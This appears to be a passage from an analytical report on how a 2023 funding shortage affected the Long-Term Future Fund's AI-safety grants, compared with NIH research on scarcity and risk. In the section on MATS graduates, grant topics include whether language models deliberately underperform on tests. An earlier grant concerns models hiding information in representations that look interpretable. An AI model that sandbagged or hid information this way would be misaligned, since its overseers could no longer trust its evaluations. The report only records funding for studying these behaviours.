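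Five of the 39 examples are speculative and four are long-horizon. All four long-horizon examples are also speculative, so the lists can't be used to separate the effect of risk from the effect of delay. Of those four, one was comfortably above the bar of 2.9, one was below 2.5, and two had just missed the November 2023 bar. Some of the placements are debatable. For example, someone who counted published papers as the main benefit would move the reward-learning PhD into the first column.

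The way the managers wrote the examples limits what outsiders can learn from them more than the coding does. Zhang merged details from different applications, so the weak record and the interest in agent foundations may have belonged to two different people. Merging can create or remove the link between topic and success that an outsider would want to measure. EA Funds told readers of the 2024 list to assume that even its proper nouns were fictional. In November 2023 the managers published two versions of what was evidently the same lie-detector project, one costing $45,000 and the other $50,000. The difference is harmless, but it shows that the examples follow the applications only loosely.

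The samples are also very small. If a tenth of the applications in the top group had been long-horizon, three random picks would have missed all of them 73% of the time. One reader of the August list also noticed that each application had the same chance of selection whatever its cost. The Fund's grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th. In a group with one $100,000 theory stipend and ten $10,000 training grants, the stipend would take half the money, but a single random pick would select it only one time in eleven.

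In November, Parikh and Zhang chose promising rejected applications to show donors what more money could fund, and did not claim to have picked them at random. They warned that other managers might have described the Fund's marginal grants differently.

### Subjects that few people applied to study

In September 2023, donors asked about work that rarely appeared on these lists. Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems of AI, asked whether the Fund had rejected promising metaphilosophy proposals for lack of money. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical problems are and how people make progress on them. Wei Dai worried that people, or the AI systems that succeed them, might make irreversible decisions before they are any good at philosophy.

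Zhang shared the worry but couldn't remember any applications on the subject. The closest were a few on unusual uses of decision theory. Zhang also didn't know how to tell whether someone was making real progress. Wei Dai answered that funders had to rely on their own philosophical judgement or someone else's, and that the lack of a better method was a large part of the reason to study metaphilosophy. More donations would not have helped the managers assess the work, and they had apparently not rejected any applications for it.

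Zhang gave a similar answer about non-human welfare. Zhang expected most of the moral value in the far future to belong to minds very different from human ones, and thought people were likely to underestimate how much such minds matter. But Zhang doubted that the Fund often, or ever, received competitive applications that specialised in helping non-humans in the long-term future. Most applicants wanted to prevent extinction or other catastrophes, and a few wanted to help people think or forecast better.

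Parikh remembered that the Fund had supported some work on digital sentience, and he wanted to see more. He expected the bar to fall and thought such work could then compete with AI safety grants. Zhang also said that several kinds of research on digital minds could be competitive, especially at a lower bar. These are the clearest statements by any manager that a shortage of money was keeping out a specific long-horizon subject. But the managers were describing imagined projects, since they had few real ones to judge. The August list had placed a person who might study digital sentience above the higher bar, which again suggests that a good applicant could make up for an unusual subject.

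A shortage could also have reduced the number of such applications, an effect that records of rejected applications would not show. Lawrence Chan said that the Fund did little or no active solicitation, so it depended on the applications it received. When the organiser of another funding platform offered to send the Fund a regular digest of projects, Zhang replied that the Fund lacked the time and money to look for new grants over the next few weeks. In August, by contrast, the managers had said that with $10 million they might start projects of their own choosing. A funder may have to look for applicants in a subject that has hardly any, and the managers planned to do that only when they had money to spare.

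Habryka guessed that, among projects with indirect benefits, the managers were especially likely to disagree about efforts to help people reason better. Such efforts might improve people's work for decades, but they do not directly solve a technical problem. Zhang said he was less certain than many grantmakers about the relative value of different kinds of work, and that he might not have adjusted enough to the new scarcity. That would have made him slower than others to drop whole subjects when money ran short.

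### Short timelines and the demand for a moratorium

Before calling for a global halt to AI development, Colbourn asked the managers when the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, and how likely catastrophe would be if it came then. Eth put that date less than a decade away and the overall chance of catastrophe at about 30%. Eth doubted that a modest shift in the forecast mattered much, but knowing the exact year would have affected some of the Fund's decisions.

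Colbourn replied that a shift mattered a lot if it meant a 10% chance as early as 2023 or 2024, because most resources should then go to campaigning for a moratorium. Zhang asked which grants the Fund had been wrong to make, or wrong not to make, if timelines were shorter. Colbourn did not know who had applied, but suggested supporting eight new organisations and campaigners, including PauseAI and the Campaign for AI Safety, as well as two older organisations. Colbourn conceded that the problem might be a lack of applications.

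In a second thread, Colbourn asked the managers to consider funding efforts to slow AI down, and hoped that someone would set up a fund solely for that purpose. Chan, who had already supported such work through Lightspeed Grants, was sympathetic but again said the Fund could choose only from the applications it received.

Parikh was more doubtful. If a pause stops companies from training larger models while computer chips keep improving and piling up, the companies may be able to make a sudden leap when the pause ends. Parikh worried about this "compute overhang" more than most of the other managers did, and thought that plans that avoided it were unlikely to be adopted. Colbourn answered that a moratorium should last until the whole world agreed that more powerful models were safe. By then a taboo might also have formed, as with human cloning, where governments do not have to keep shutting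 down secret laboratories. Colbourn regarded a well-known proposal for a six-month pause as only a first step.

The comparison with cloning is weaker than it looks, because cloning a person has never offered the commercial or military advantages that many people expect from AI. But Parikh's objection doesn't support slow research either. If Colbourn was right about timelines and Parikh was right about moratoriums, theory and campaigning would have done little good, and the best grants would have been for quick technical or policy work.

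Zhang noted elsewhere in the discussion that the Fund might not be legally allowed to support political projects aimed at legislation, because it was part of Effective Ventures. The Fund may therefore have been unable to support some of the work Colbourn wanted, however much money it had.

Moving money from theory to a moratorium campaign would not have made the Fund more cautious. A small campaign for a global ban is speculative in the strict sense, because it is very unlikely to succeed but would be enormously valuable if it did. Colbourn was asking the managers to act sooner. Eth's answer gives little evidence that timelines had already pushed the managers away from long-horizon work in 2023.

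Another participant asked whether it was better to spend money soon because AI might make money worthless. Eth thought that could happen, but he also thought money might become more useful if it could buy valuable labour from AI systems. He expected each further dollar spent on research in a given year to do less good than the last, which is a reason for the field to spread its spending over time. He said this would hardly affect the Fund because of its policy on saving.

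### The case that the Fund filled gaps

The managers also had reason to protect unusual work because other funders might not pay for it. In December 2024, during another fundraising season, one of them argued that somebody had to support early-stage researchers outside the large AI companies, help people move into the field, back independent critics of those companies, and respond quickly to strange but promising ideas. Many large funders, the manager said, would not make small grants, kept to established areas, accepted applications only at certain times, or worried too much about publicity.

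The manager estimated that the Fund needed well over $1 million a year to do all this. At about $100,000 per person per year, $1 million pays for ten person-years of work. Split between training and research, it might support 5 to 10 people entering the field and 2 to 5 full-time independent researchers. The manager acknowledged that the same money could buy 200,000 or more mosquito nets, and that the argument, which did not estimate what the researchers achieved, was not a full case for donating.

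Work that only one funder supports is also not necessarily valuable, since other funders may have considered it and sensibly declined. The argument for funding it is strongest where they declined for reasons unrelated to merit, such as the cost of processing a $30,000 grant.

The August 2023 list ranked applications by average score, with no separate adjustment for whether someone else would pay, and the contractor at a leading institution was in the top tier. A fund that only filled gaps left by other funders would probably become more speculative in a shortage, because it would leave the contractor to a larger funder and keep the theorist whom nobody else would support. The managers tried to refer applicants elsewhere, but they had not promised to reserve money for those with no alternative.

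A reader of the 2024 argument asked whether career grants should be left mostly to Open Philanthropy so that the Fund could explore what Open Philanthropy was unwilling to support. The Fund was already moving partly in that direction. It had been making fewer career grants to beginners, because training courses and mentoring programmes now served many of them, and more grants to people in mid-career or with enough training to do useful research. More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical round of the MATS programme (formerly SERI MATS) applied to the Fund.

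That change would make the Fund's grants look safer and quicker to produce results, since a trained researcher is less risky to fund than a beginner. But the managers' stated reason was that other organisations had started to help beginners, not that the Fund was short of money. A drop in upskilling grants after 2023 would therefore not by itself show that the shortfall was the cause.

Some of the replacements the managers had hoped for were slow to arrive. In September 2023 Linch said people had been discussing closing the Fund in favour of another organisation since early 2022, but had become more pessimistic about the alternatives over the following 18 months. By August 2026 the managers could point to large programmes at other organisations as a reason to close. But the Long-Term Future Fund closure announcement did not list agent foundations or digital sentience among the subjects those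 programmes covered, and a fund for technical AI safety would not necessarily support either.

EA Funds expects only a small minority of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to go to digital sentience. It still wants to find projects that no funder would have thought to request. It argues that open applications are the best way to do this, because many other funders first decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it. The old Fund also took open applications, but Zhang could not recall it receiving any on metaphilosophy.

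## What the Fund paid for before, during and after the shortage

The Fund approved far fewer applications once money ran short, but the average approved grant rose from about $34,600 to $39,600. EA Funds funded 30% of the applications it received between March 2022 and March 2023 (263 of 878). Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that the Fund approved 19% between May 2023 and March 2024 (159 of 825).

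Bergal, Zhang and colleagues had published figures in the same format for January 2022 to April 2023, which allows a closer comparison. In a desk rejection, managers reject an application without fully evaluating it.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applications approved | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Share approved, leaving out desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
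| Money recommended | $13.0 million | $6.29 million |
| Money recommended per month | About $810,000 | About $570,000 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Average grant paid | About $37,200 | About $38,000 |

The 37% here and the 30% from EA Funds cover mostly the same months, so they should be closer. Most likely, the 878 applications included some that were still undecided or that applicants had withdrawn. At the monthly rates the Fund published, it would have received nearly 1,200 applications between January 2022 and April 2023, but 327 grants at a 37.4% approval rate imply only about 870. So the approval rate among applications that got a decision fell by almost half.

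The higher bar explains a good part of the fall in the approval rate. The managers had estimated that a bar of 2.5 would have excluded 28% of their earlier 2022 grants, which would reduce an approval rate of 37% to about 27%. The bar rose further in the summer of 2023, and weaker applications may explain the rest. An increase in hopeless applications doesn't explain the fall, because desk rejections went down from about a quarter of applications to 19%.

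The managers could have stretched the money by paying people less. They usually aimed to pay new grantees about 70% of what they would earn in industry. Habryka wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he had been rethinking stipends since FTX collapsed. With lower stipends, the Fund could better survive a sudden loss of income but would lose some talented people, and he had not made up his mind. Repeat grants suggest that pay stayed about the same. Logan Smith, an independent alignment researcher, received $40,000 for six months in both 2022 and 2023. One-year stipends rose from $180,000 to $200,000 for Wentworth and fell from $100,000 to $80,000 for David Udell, another alignment researcher.

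### Sorting the grants by type

The two payout reports list the purpose, size and date of 383 grants. The table sorts them by purpose within each of four periods. The funding bar was 2.0 in the first period and 2.5 in the second. It peaked in the third and came back down around the start of the fourth.

Each grant appears in only one row. Individual research or study on a theoretical question about agents, goals or learning counts as theory, even if the grantee also planned other work. Small workshops on such questions also count. Theory includes singular learning theory and shard theory, which is about how rewards in training shape a system's values. Upskilling covers study and career changes whose main aim is not a specific research project. Training programmes for other people count as community work. Evaluations share a row with other technical research because many grantees described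 their project only in vague terms such as "AI safety research".

| Type of grant | January to October 2022 | November 2022 to July 2023 | August to December 2023 | January to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and agent foundations | 13 ($795,000) | 21 ($801,000) | 5 ($125,000) | 4 ($355,000) |
| Interpretability | 6 ($338,000) | 13 ($691,000) | 14 ($548,000) | 9 ($545,000) |
| Evaluations and other technical AI safety | 44 ($1,426,000) | 23 ($738,000) | 10 ($342,000) | 10 ($329,000) |
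| Governance and policy | 10 ($531,000) | 10 ($172,000) | 9 ($174,000) | 2 ($40,000) |
| Upskilling and career changes | 30 ($508,000) | 29 ($610,000) | 4 ($241,000) | 4 ($120,000) |
| Biosecurity and other catastrophes | 15 ($303,000) | 5 ($72,000) | 2 ($7,000) | 4 ($139,000) |
| Community, outreach and everything else | 46 ($2,924,000) | 28 ($969,000) | 5 ($117,000) | 8 ($699,000) |
| All dated grants | 164 ($6,825,000) | 129 ($4,054,000) | 49 ($1,554,000) | 41 ($2,226,000) |

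Other people would classify some of these grants differently. The ARM Fund, for example, lists Alan Chan's research visit on non-myopia under "building research capacity", while this report counts it as technical research. The table omits six grants that Zhang and colleagues wrote up at length, because they have no award date. None was for theory, but two were large community grants, of $121,575 to Robert Miles and $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development. If both belong in the third period, community spending in that period was nearly three times what the table shows.

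### Theory during the shortage

Theory's share of the Fund's money fell from 20% between November 2022 and July 2023 to 8% in the last five months of 2023, then recovered to 16% in early 2024. This pattern would be expected if the shortage had led the Fund to cut theory more than other work.

In the second period the Fund gave Kosoy a grant similar to the one it had made him in late 2020, and gave Alex Altair $8,000 to develop a framework for thinking about optimisation. Its largest theory grant was $220,000 to Alexander Turner for a year of work on shard theory and the interpretability of reinforcement learning. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, disagreed quite strongly with Turner's choice of research directions. But Turner had done better work in them than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it was especially important to reward research that showed he might be wrong. He thought the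 Fund's grants to Turner were probably among the best it had made in recent years.

The Fund paid for nothing on that scale in the next five months. Two of the five theory grants were retroactive, paying Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas $14,880 each for a finished study of Goodhart effects, which occur when optimising a measure makes it a worse guide to what people want. A retroactive grant may encourage other theorists, but the Fund takes little risk on the result. Another $5,000 supported a small workshop.

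The two remaining grants funded longer-term research. Zachary Furman received $40,000 for research on singular learning theory. Cole Wyeth received $50,000 towards a PhD on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. Wyeth planned to extend the model to agents that can reason about and modify themselves. Wyeth's grant is about as speculative and long-term as the Fund's grants get. The managers awarded it in November 2023, when they were narrowly rejecting other theory projects for lack of money.

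After its funding bar fell, the Fund gave Wentworth $200,000 to continue work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to divide the world into the same concepts. His plan now included building products to test the theory in practice, so even this grant could produce some feedback earlier. The Fund also gave $100,000 to Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to AI safety.

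The number of theory grants is weaker evidence of a squeeze. Theory made up 16% of grants in the second period and 10% in both the third and fourth, so its share by number did not recover. The drop could also be due to chance. If the true share had stayed at 16%, a batch of 49 grants would include five or fewer theory grants about one time in six.

The dollar figures also depend on a few grants and on what counts as theory. Without Wentworth's grant, theory's share of the money in early 2024 would have been under 8%, no higher than during the shortage. If Turner's grant counted as interpretability, theory's share before the shortage would be 14%, not 20%. If singular learning theory did not count as theory, the shares in the last two periods would be 5% and 11%, which is still a recovery but one that depends on two grants.

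The first period is a bigger problem for the squeeze explanation. Money was easiest to get between January and October 2022, so by that explanation theory should have done at least as well then as in the following nine months. But it received only 12% of the money and 8% of the grants. The Fund made some substantial theory grants, including $180,000 to Wentworth and $64,000 to Daniel Herrmann for a PhD on embedded agency, but it spent far more on community work and various other projects, including the forecasting site Manifold Markets and a $250,000 conference. Theory's share therefore grew when the bar first rose, and shrank only when the bar rose further.

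### Large grants disappeared and came back

The size of grants changed more with the shortage than their subject did. Grants of $100,000 or more made up 11% of grants in the first period (18 of 164) and 6% in the second (8 of 129). Only one of the 49 grants dated between August and December 2023 was that large, $115,000 for a master's degree, although Miles's undated grant probably belongs to those months too. In early 2024, seven of 41 grants (17%) were $100,000 or more.

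Among grants with recorded dates, the average was about $32,000 from August to December 2023 and $54,000 in the next four months. The overall averages don't show this difference because the second payout report covers both the leanest months and the recovery.

A fund that has to budget month to month has an obvious reason to avoid large commitments. The dated grants from the last five months of 2023 averaged about $310,000 a month. A single $200,000 stipend would have taken nearly two-thirds of one month's total and left several applicants for smaller grants with nothing.

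This matters for theory because established theorists tend to ask for a full year's pay. Seven of the 34 grants of $100,000 or more went to theory: three in the first period, two in the second, none in the third and two in the fourth. Theory's share of smaller grants did not recover, going from 10% in the third period to 6% in the fourth. The shortage may therefore have delayed expensive grants of every kind, and so lowered theory's share of the dollars, without making the managers less willing to wait for results.

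Wentworth's case fits this explanation. The one-year stipend from September 2022 would have run out around the peak of the shortage, and the Fund did not award the next one until January 2024. But Wentworth may have applied late or had money left over.

Grants for community work followed the same pattern. The Fund's largest grants of early 2024 included $272,800 to Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, and $140,000 to a coordinator of rationality meetups. Neither kind of work is very slow or hard to explain, but the Fund made few such grants in late 2023.

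### Who lost out most

Upskilling showed the clearest fall, from 22% of grants in the second period to 8% in the third. Wentworth had predicted roughly this in July 2023 for a field short of money. But upskilling still made up only 10% of grants in early 2024, when the funding bar had come down. That suggests a more lasting cause, such as the training programmes that the managers later said had taken over much of this work.

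Grants for smaller experiments may also have disappeared. In 2022 the Fund gave $2,000 to study the history of philanthropy-driven movements, $4,000 for research on creatine and cognition, and $44,000 to pilot a hardware laboratory. Such projects are hard to sort by risk or time horizon, but few of the later grants resemble them.

The Fund still made some speculative grants during the worst months of the shortage. In October 2023 Alexander Mann received $36,000 to design a "longtermist industrial conglomerate" held to its purpose by an economy based on reputation. Scott Viteri received $10,000 for computing to test a training technique, in the hope that OpenAI or Anthropic would use it in their next large model.

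Some cases suggest that the managers became more willing to fund speculative work when the funding bar fell. In July 2023 Sviatoslav Chalnev received $35,000 for interpretability research and software tools. Chalnev's next grant, for $40,000 in April 2024, had the stated aim of adding "more speculative ideas" to alignment research.

The Fund also returned to funding work on digital sentience. It had made two small grants on AI consciousness, in July 2022 and April 2023, but none of its dated grants from August to December 2023 was on the subject. In January 2024 it gave an anonymous researcher $27,450 to explore neglected areas "such as digital sentience". This pattern fits Parikh's prediction that such work could compete once the funding bar was lower, though three grants in 28 months are too few to establish a trend.

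### The applicants changed too

The changes in the table may have begun with the applicants. The stated aim of the Fund's $316,000 grant to SERI MATS in June 2022 was to increase "the number of alignment theorists". Several early graduates went on to work on theory. Nicky Pochinkov received $50,000 for theoretical alignment research in September 2022, and Udell received $100,000 for conceptual work in October.

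By early 2024, MATS graduates were asking for money mostly to study existing models. Ten of the 41 grants in that period were for people continuing work or study after the programme, compared with at least four of 49 in the previous period. Their subjects included how well language models recognise their own writing and whether models deliberately underperform on tests. Only one of the ten grants was for theory, $17,500 for Garrett Baker's project on singular learning theory. If the Fund's main source of new researchers had turned to experiments, theory's share of grants would have fallen without any change in how managers judged it.

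These applicants also often needed quick decisions, so managers short of cash might have postponed a grant to a theorist who could wait, even if they valued both projects equally.

Established grantees also changed subject. Pochinkov's next grant, $71,695 in October 2023, was for studying how the abilities of language models separate into parts. Smith moved from tools for alignment researchers to shard theory and then to interpretability. The Fund kept paying both, so it had not dropped them for doing theory. Pochinkov and Smith may have expected experiments to be easier to fund, but language models had also become much more capable and easier to study. Three of the 164 grants in the first period mentioned language models by name in their stated purposes, compared with nine of 49 during the shortage. The later descriptions are longer, which probably exaggerates the increase.

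Governance grants also depended on who applied. A reader of the report by Zhang and colleagues asked why nearly everything in it was technical. One of the Fund's managers replied that the Fund received few applications for policy work. Many good policy organisations could hire junior people, who were often better off with a job than with a grant to work alone.

Outsiders could tell whether theorists' success rate fell further than other applicants' only if the Fund published its rejected applications by subject.

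### Missing grants and late decisions

The manager who explained the lack of policy grants said a second reason was that the "EA brand" made it difficult to publicise the ones the Fund did make. Policy grants may therefore be more likely than others to be missing from the table.

Thirteen grantees, who received a total of $529,819, asked that their grants not be reported publicly. That is about a tenth of the money paid between May 2023 and March 2024. In the earlier period, 52 grantees who received $1.41 million made the same request. If all thirteen later grants had been for theory and had fallen within the shortage, theory's share of the money in those months would have been 31%, higher than in any other period. That is very unlikely, since the thirteen were probably spread over different months and subjects, but the missing grants are large compared with the differences in the table.

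The 25 grantees who asked only for anonymity are less of a problem, because the Fund still published what the money was for. Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of such grants. Anonymity was meant to protect personal privacy or dangerous information, and Zhang suspected that some people now requested it just because they found it annoying to have their funding source made public. Another manager disagreed.

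The grant dates are another source of error. The Fund had filed at least twelve of the grants dated August to October 2023, including Furman's, under the second quarter of that year, before the bar reached its peak. Moving all twelve back to the second period leaves 37 grants in the third, of which four (11%) are for theory, so the result barely changes. But only some of the grants dated to those months reflect how managers chose when money was tightest.

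Approval did not guarantee prompt payment either. The managers approved Turner's $220,000 grant in April 2023 but had not paid it when they published their report that summer. By the following spring, the Fund had approved 18 more grants than it had paid, a difference of about $930,000. Some of the unpaid grantees may have been waiting for legal checks, and others may have found a job or another funder.

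The last four months in the table are also a short period for judging recovery. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants made by all its funds up to 2025, so someone could extend the comparison by sorting the Fund's later grants in the same way. Even if the later grants still lacked theory, it would be difficult to blame the 2023 shortage, because other funders had started large AI safety programmes in the meantime and Parikh had begun to avoid grants that were awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism to process.

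### Interpretability and the sparse autoencoder grants

Interpretability gained the most during the shortage. Its share of the money rose from 5% in the first period to 17% in the second and 35% in the third. Theory and interpretability together received 43% in the leanest months, more than in any other period. Not all interpretability research is speculative, but much of it was untested in 2023. The slower kind of uncertain research declined, but these increases are some evidence against a general retreat from uncertain research.

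Some of the Fund's best-known interpretability grants paid for work on sparse autoencoders. A single unit inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the unit does. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large set of "features", only a few of which can be active at a time. If the method works, many of the features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a place or a type of error in code.

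The Fund had backed people in this area before anyone knew whether the method would work. It had supported Smith for about two years, at $40,000 every six months. Hoagy Cunningham received $20,000 in October 2022 for a project on preventing models from hiding information in representations that look easy to interpret. In 2023 Cunningham, Smith and others published a paper showing that sparse autoencoders could find highly interpretable features in language models. That October, while its bar for funding was still high, the Fund gave Smith another $40,000 and Cunningham $35,923 to continue their work.

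Anthropic published similar research at about the same time. It later used the method to make "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had strengthened the corresponding feature. Zhang described the sparse autoencoder work by independent researchers and Anthropic as some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. Zhang also believed that Anthropic later hired some of the researchers the Fund had supported.

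A senior figure in technical AI safety, who did not work at Anthropic, read a draft and strongly disagreed. This person thought Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because its evidence was strong enough for other researchers to build on, while the independent work had not settled the matter. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted lacking the expertise to judge.

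If the critic is right that Anthropic would have published its results anyway, the Fund's money made less difference than the excitement suggests, though the stipends still trained people a leading laboratory wanted to hire. Either way, the grants show that a speculative project can produce results within about a year, so a fund under pressure to be quick need not avoid that kind of risk.

The method has since come to look less promising. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after finding that a simpler technique was better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Even a grant that produces results quickly can therefore look very successful after one year and less so after two.

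By April 2024 the managers had decided to be stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the individual steps of a model's computation. They explained that the field had become less neglected because, partly thanks to the Fund's own grantees, others were now paying for this research and hiring people to do it. That reason is unrelated to the Fund's income, although the timing makes the change look like a consequence of the shortage ending. Zhang and colleagues called the change mild to moderate and hoped it would encourage work on other technical approaches. Interpretability's share of the money fell to 24% in early 2024, even with an anonymous grant of $275,000 for a research platform.

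### What happened to past grants

The best way to judge the Fund's choices would be to compare what different types of grant achieved. In 2023 its managers were planning evaluations of past grants, with upskilling grants as one focus. They hoped to involve outside groups to reduce bias and make the results easier to share. A lightweight internal review had suggested that upskilling grants were often useful, though the managers had been making them in large numbers for only a year or two.

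Giving What We Can evaluated the Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it when recommending where donors should give to reduce global catastrophic risks. It judged the Fund as a whole, so its decision does not show whether theory or interpretability was the better use of the money.

Zhang and colleagues described the results of several individual grants. Joshua Clymer spent $1,500 on computing and produced a paper and a public benchmark, which tested whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. The models did not reliably do so. Gabriel Mukobi, who received $40,680 towards a master's degree, published several papers, finished early and got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn research on steering language models into academic papers. Two preprints had appeared by spring 2024,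 but neither had been formally published.

Miles's grant was harder to assess. He had released no videos for about a year before a long one in 2024, and much of his advice to researchers was private. Zhang thought his other work was unlikely to be as valuable as his videos, but the grant's primary investigator still considered it significantly more valuable than the Fund's marginal grants.

These results can all be seen within a year or two. Zhang and colleagues chose examples that would interest donors and warned that the examples were not typical. None was a grant for agent foundations. An evaluator in 2024 could have counted Clymer's benchmark as a success but could hardly have judged Wyeth's PhD, which had only just begun.

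## What studies of other research funders show about scarcity and risk

The Fund made too few grants in its leanest months to show whether scarcity makes grantmakers cautious, but larger funders have made tens of thousands of grants in both well-funded and lean years. Researchers have studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, the most. The NIH relies on peer review, in which other scientists score each proposal, and the proposals with the best scores usually get funded.

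Even so, the evidence is limited. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, summarised 105 papers and found "a remarkable paucity of evidence" about how efficiently peer review allocates money. Most of the research examines whether reviewers dislike unusual work in general, and only a few studies compare funding choices made under larger and smaller budgets.

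### Asking scientists to give up a project

Francis Collins, who directed the NIH from 2009 to 2021, said that the conservatism of its peer review "invariably worsens when funding is very tight". *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) tested this with 250 scientists who had won NIH grants. Each scientist saw ten projects with scores from an imaginary review panel and chose four to fund. The researchers then cut the budget and asked the scientists which of the four they would drop. Finally, they asked which of the six rejected projects the scientists would add if there were money for five.

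The scientists were more likely to drop projects that had divided the panel. When the variance of a project's scores was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dropping it rose by about 19% (coefficient 0.17), though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 39%. The average score mattered much more, and a project whose average was one standard deviation better had 56% lower odds of being dropped. When the budget grew, disagreement had no clear effect on which project the scientists added. Collins may be right about cuts, but the experiment found no sign that extra money makes reviewers bolder.

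In a companion experiment with no change of budget, another 313 scientists mildly preferred divisive projects. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement raised the chance of choosing a project by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 18 points for a similar increase in the average score. A shortage seems to have outweighed that preference. But the wording of the task could also explain the difference between the experiments, because asking people to drop projects rather than pick them may lead them to look for faults instead of merits.

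The scientists had no money at stake, and only 9% of those the researchers contacted finished either experiment. Disagreement is also a rough measure of uncertainty, because it does not distinguish a project with a large upside from one that is merely hard to judge. In the threshold model, raising the bar affects those two kinds of project very differently. The experiment did not measure time to payoff.

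### What the NIH did with extra money

If funders support fewer risky projects when money is short, they should support more when they suddenly receive extra. In 2009 Congress gave the NIH $10.4 billion as part of an economic stimulus. The NIH spent about $1.7 billion of it on some 4,500 projects that reviewers had rated well but that it could not previously afford. Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared these with projects funded from the regular budget.

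The rescued projects looked safer than the regular ones. The regular projects were 2.2 percentage points more likely to produce a paper among the top 5% by citations, and their impact varied more. The two groups were about equally likely to publish nothing. The rescued projects were more likely to have an investigator who had already held an NIH grant, which contradicts the common complaint that tight budgets favour experienced investigators.

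Park and colleagues concluded that the NIH was not especially averse to risk. They measured risk by the spread of results, which is close to the strict meaning of "speculative", but their comparison has two weaknesses. First, every rescued project had narrowly missed the cut, while the regular group included the NIH's best proposals, so the regular group would probably have produced more outstanding papers whatever the reviewers thought about risk. Second, the stimulus law directed agencies to spend quickly, and the rescued grants at one NIH institute were shorter and smaller than the regular ones, according to a study that Wang (2026) describes in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. Shorter grants give researchers less time to produce exceptional results.

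The NIH budget doubled around the turn of the century. In *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, Lerchenmueller (2018) compared scientists who won their first major NIH grant before the doubling with those who won theirs near its end. Each group had a matched set of similar scientists without such a grant, to control for changes that affected everyone. The sample included 14,547 scientists. The larger budget was associated with 14% fewer papers and a 9% fall in novelty, measured by how often a paper combined subjects that nobody had combined before.

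Lerchenmueller attributed the fall mainly to top scientists choosing more predictable projects when money was easier to get, and found little sign that the NIH had started picking worse projects. When a funder can afford only the best few proposals, a solid but ordinary one is unlikely to be funded, so a shortage might push ambitious people towards more original work. That is an extrapolation, since the study covers a rising budget, and in Carson's experiment scientists' responses to cuts were not simply the reverse of their responses to increases.

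### Caution in ordinary years

Reviewers can be wary of unusual work even when the budget is steady. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues recruited 142 medical faculty members at a leading research university and randomly assigned them proposals to score from a set of 150, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. A proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked 4.5 percentile points lower. Doubts about feasibility explained only a minority of this penalty.

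In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) studied perceived risk by giving experienced reviewers mock comments on proposals and varying the strengths, weaknesses and risks mentioned. The risks predicted the reviewers' scores better than the strengths did. A reviewer's own tolerance for risk made no measurable difference to the scores, so a funder might not change them much by recruiting bolder reviewers.

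The largest study, Azoulay and Greenblatt's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), examined which of 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015 the NIH renewed. Azoulay and Greenblatt had no access to rejected applications, so they judged each grant's risk from the papers it produced. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth. The average renewal rate was 45%.

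| Type of risk | How the researchers measured it | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results | Gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cited the work but ignored its sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Change of direction | Share of subject combinations new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
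| Standing apart | Share of subject combinations absent from other funded proposals in the area | 4.0 points lower |

Grants with more novel papers were more likely to be renewed, and the effect was about as large as the opposite effect for risky grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt illustrate how novelty and risk can differ with the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. It was very novel in the 1980s but fairly simple to test, and one of its proposers swallowed the bacteria himself.

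This seems to conflict with the penalty for novelty that Boudreau and colleagues found, but their evaluators read proposals for work nobody had done yet, while NIH reviewers considering a renewal could see several years of results. A new idea may look much better once it has produced papers. The Fund's managers were usually in the same position as Boudreau's evaluators, judging early-stage ideas from applicants who had published little.

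Azoulay and Greenblatt also checked whether the penalty for risk changed as competition for NIH grants increased, and found it relatively stable. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from the trend because NIH policy changed too. Even if the penalty stayed the same in percentage points, it could have reduced applicants' chances by a larger proportion as the renewal rate fell. A steady penalty of 9.5 points would be 21% of the average renewal rate over the whole period, but 26% of the 2015 rate, which was 36%.

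Evidence from Europe and Japan is broadly similar, with an important exception. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study of the European Research Council that found a penalty for high-risk research. It also describes a 2018 study in Japan that compared projects funded through open competition with projects funded from institutions' own block budgets. The competitively funded projects were more novel on average, but this pattern held only for high-status scientists and reversed for low-status ones.

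### Why funders avoid risk, and for how long they will wait

Azoulay and Greenblatt, drawing partly on work by Chiara Franzoni and colleagues, trace caution to every stage of a grant. Applicants who expect reviewers to punish risk propose safer projects. Reviewers concentrate on whether a project is feasible, committees reward proposals that nobody dislikes, and agencies ask for preliminary evidence. Public officials also have to show politicians a record of steady success. In a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a quick-response programme, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them.

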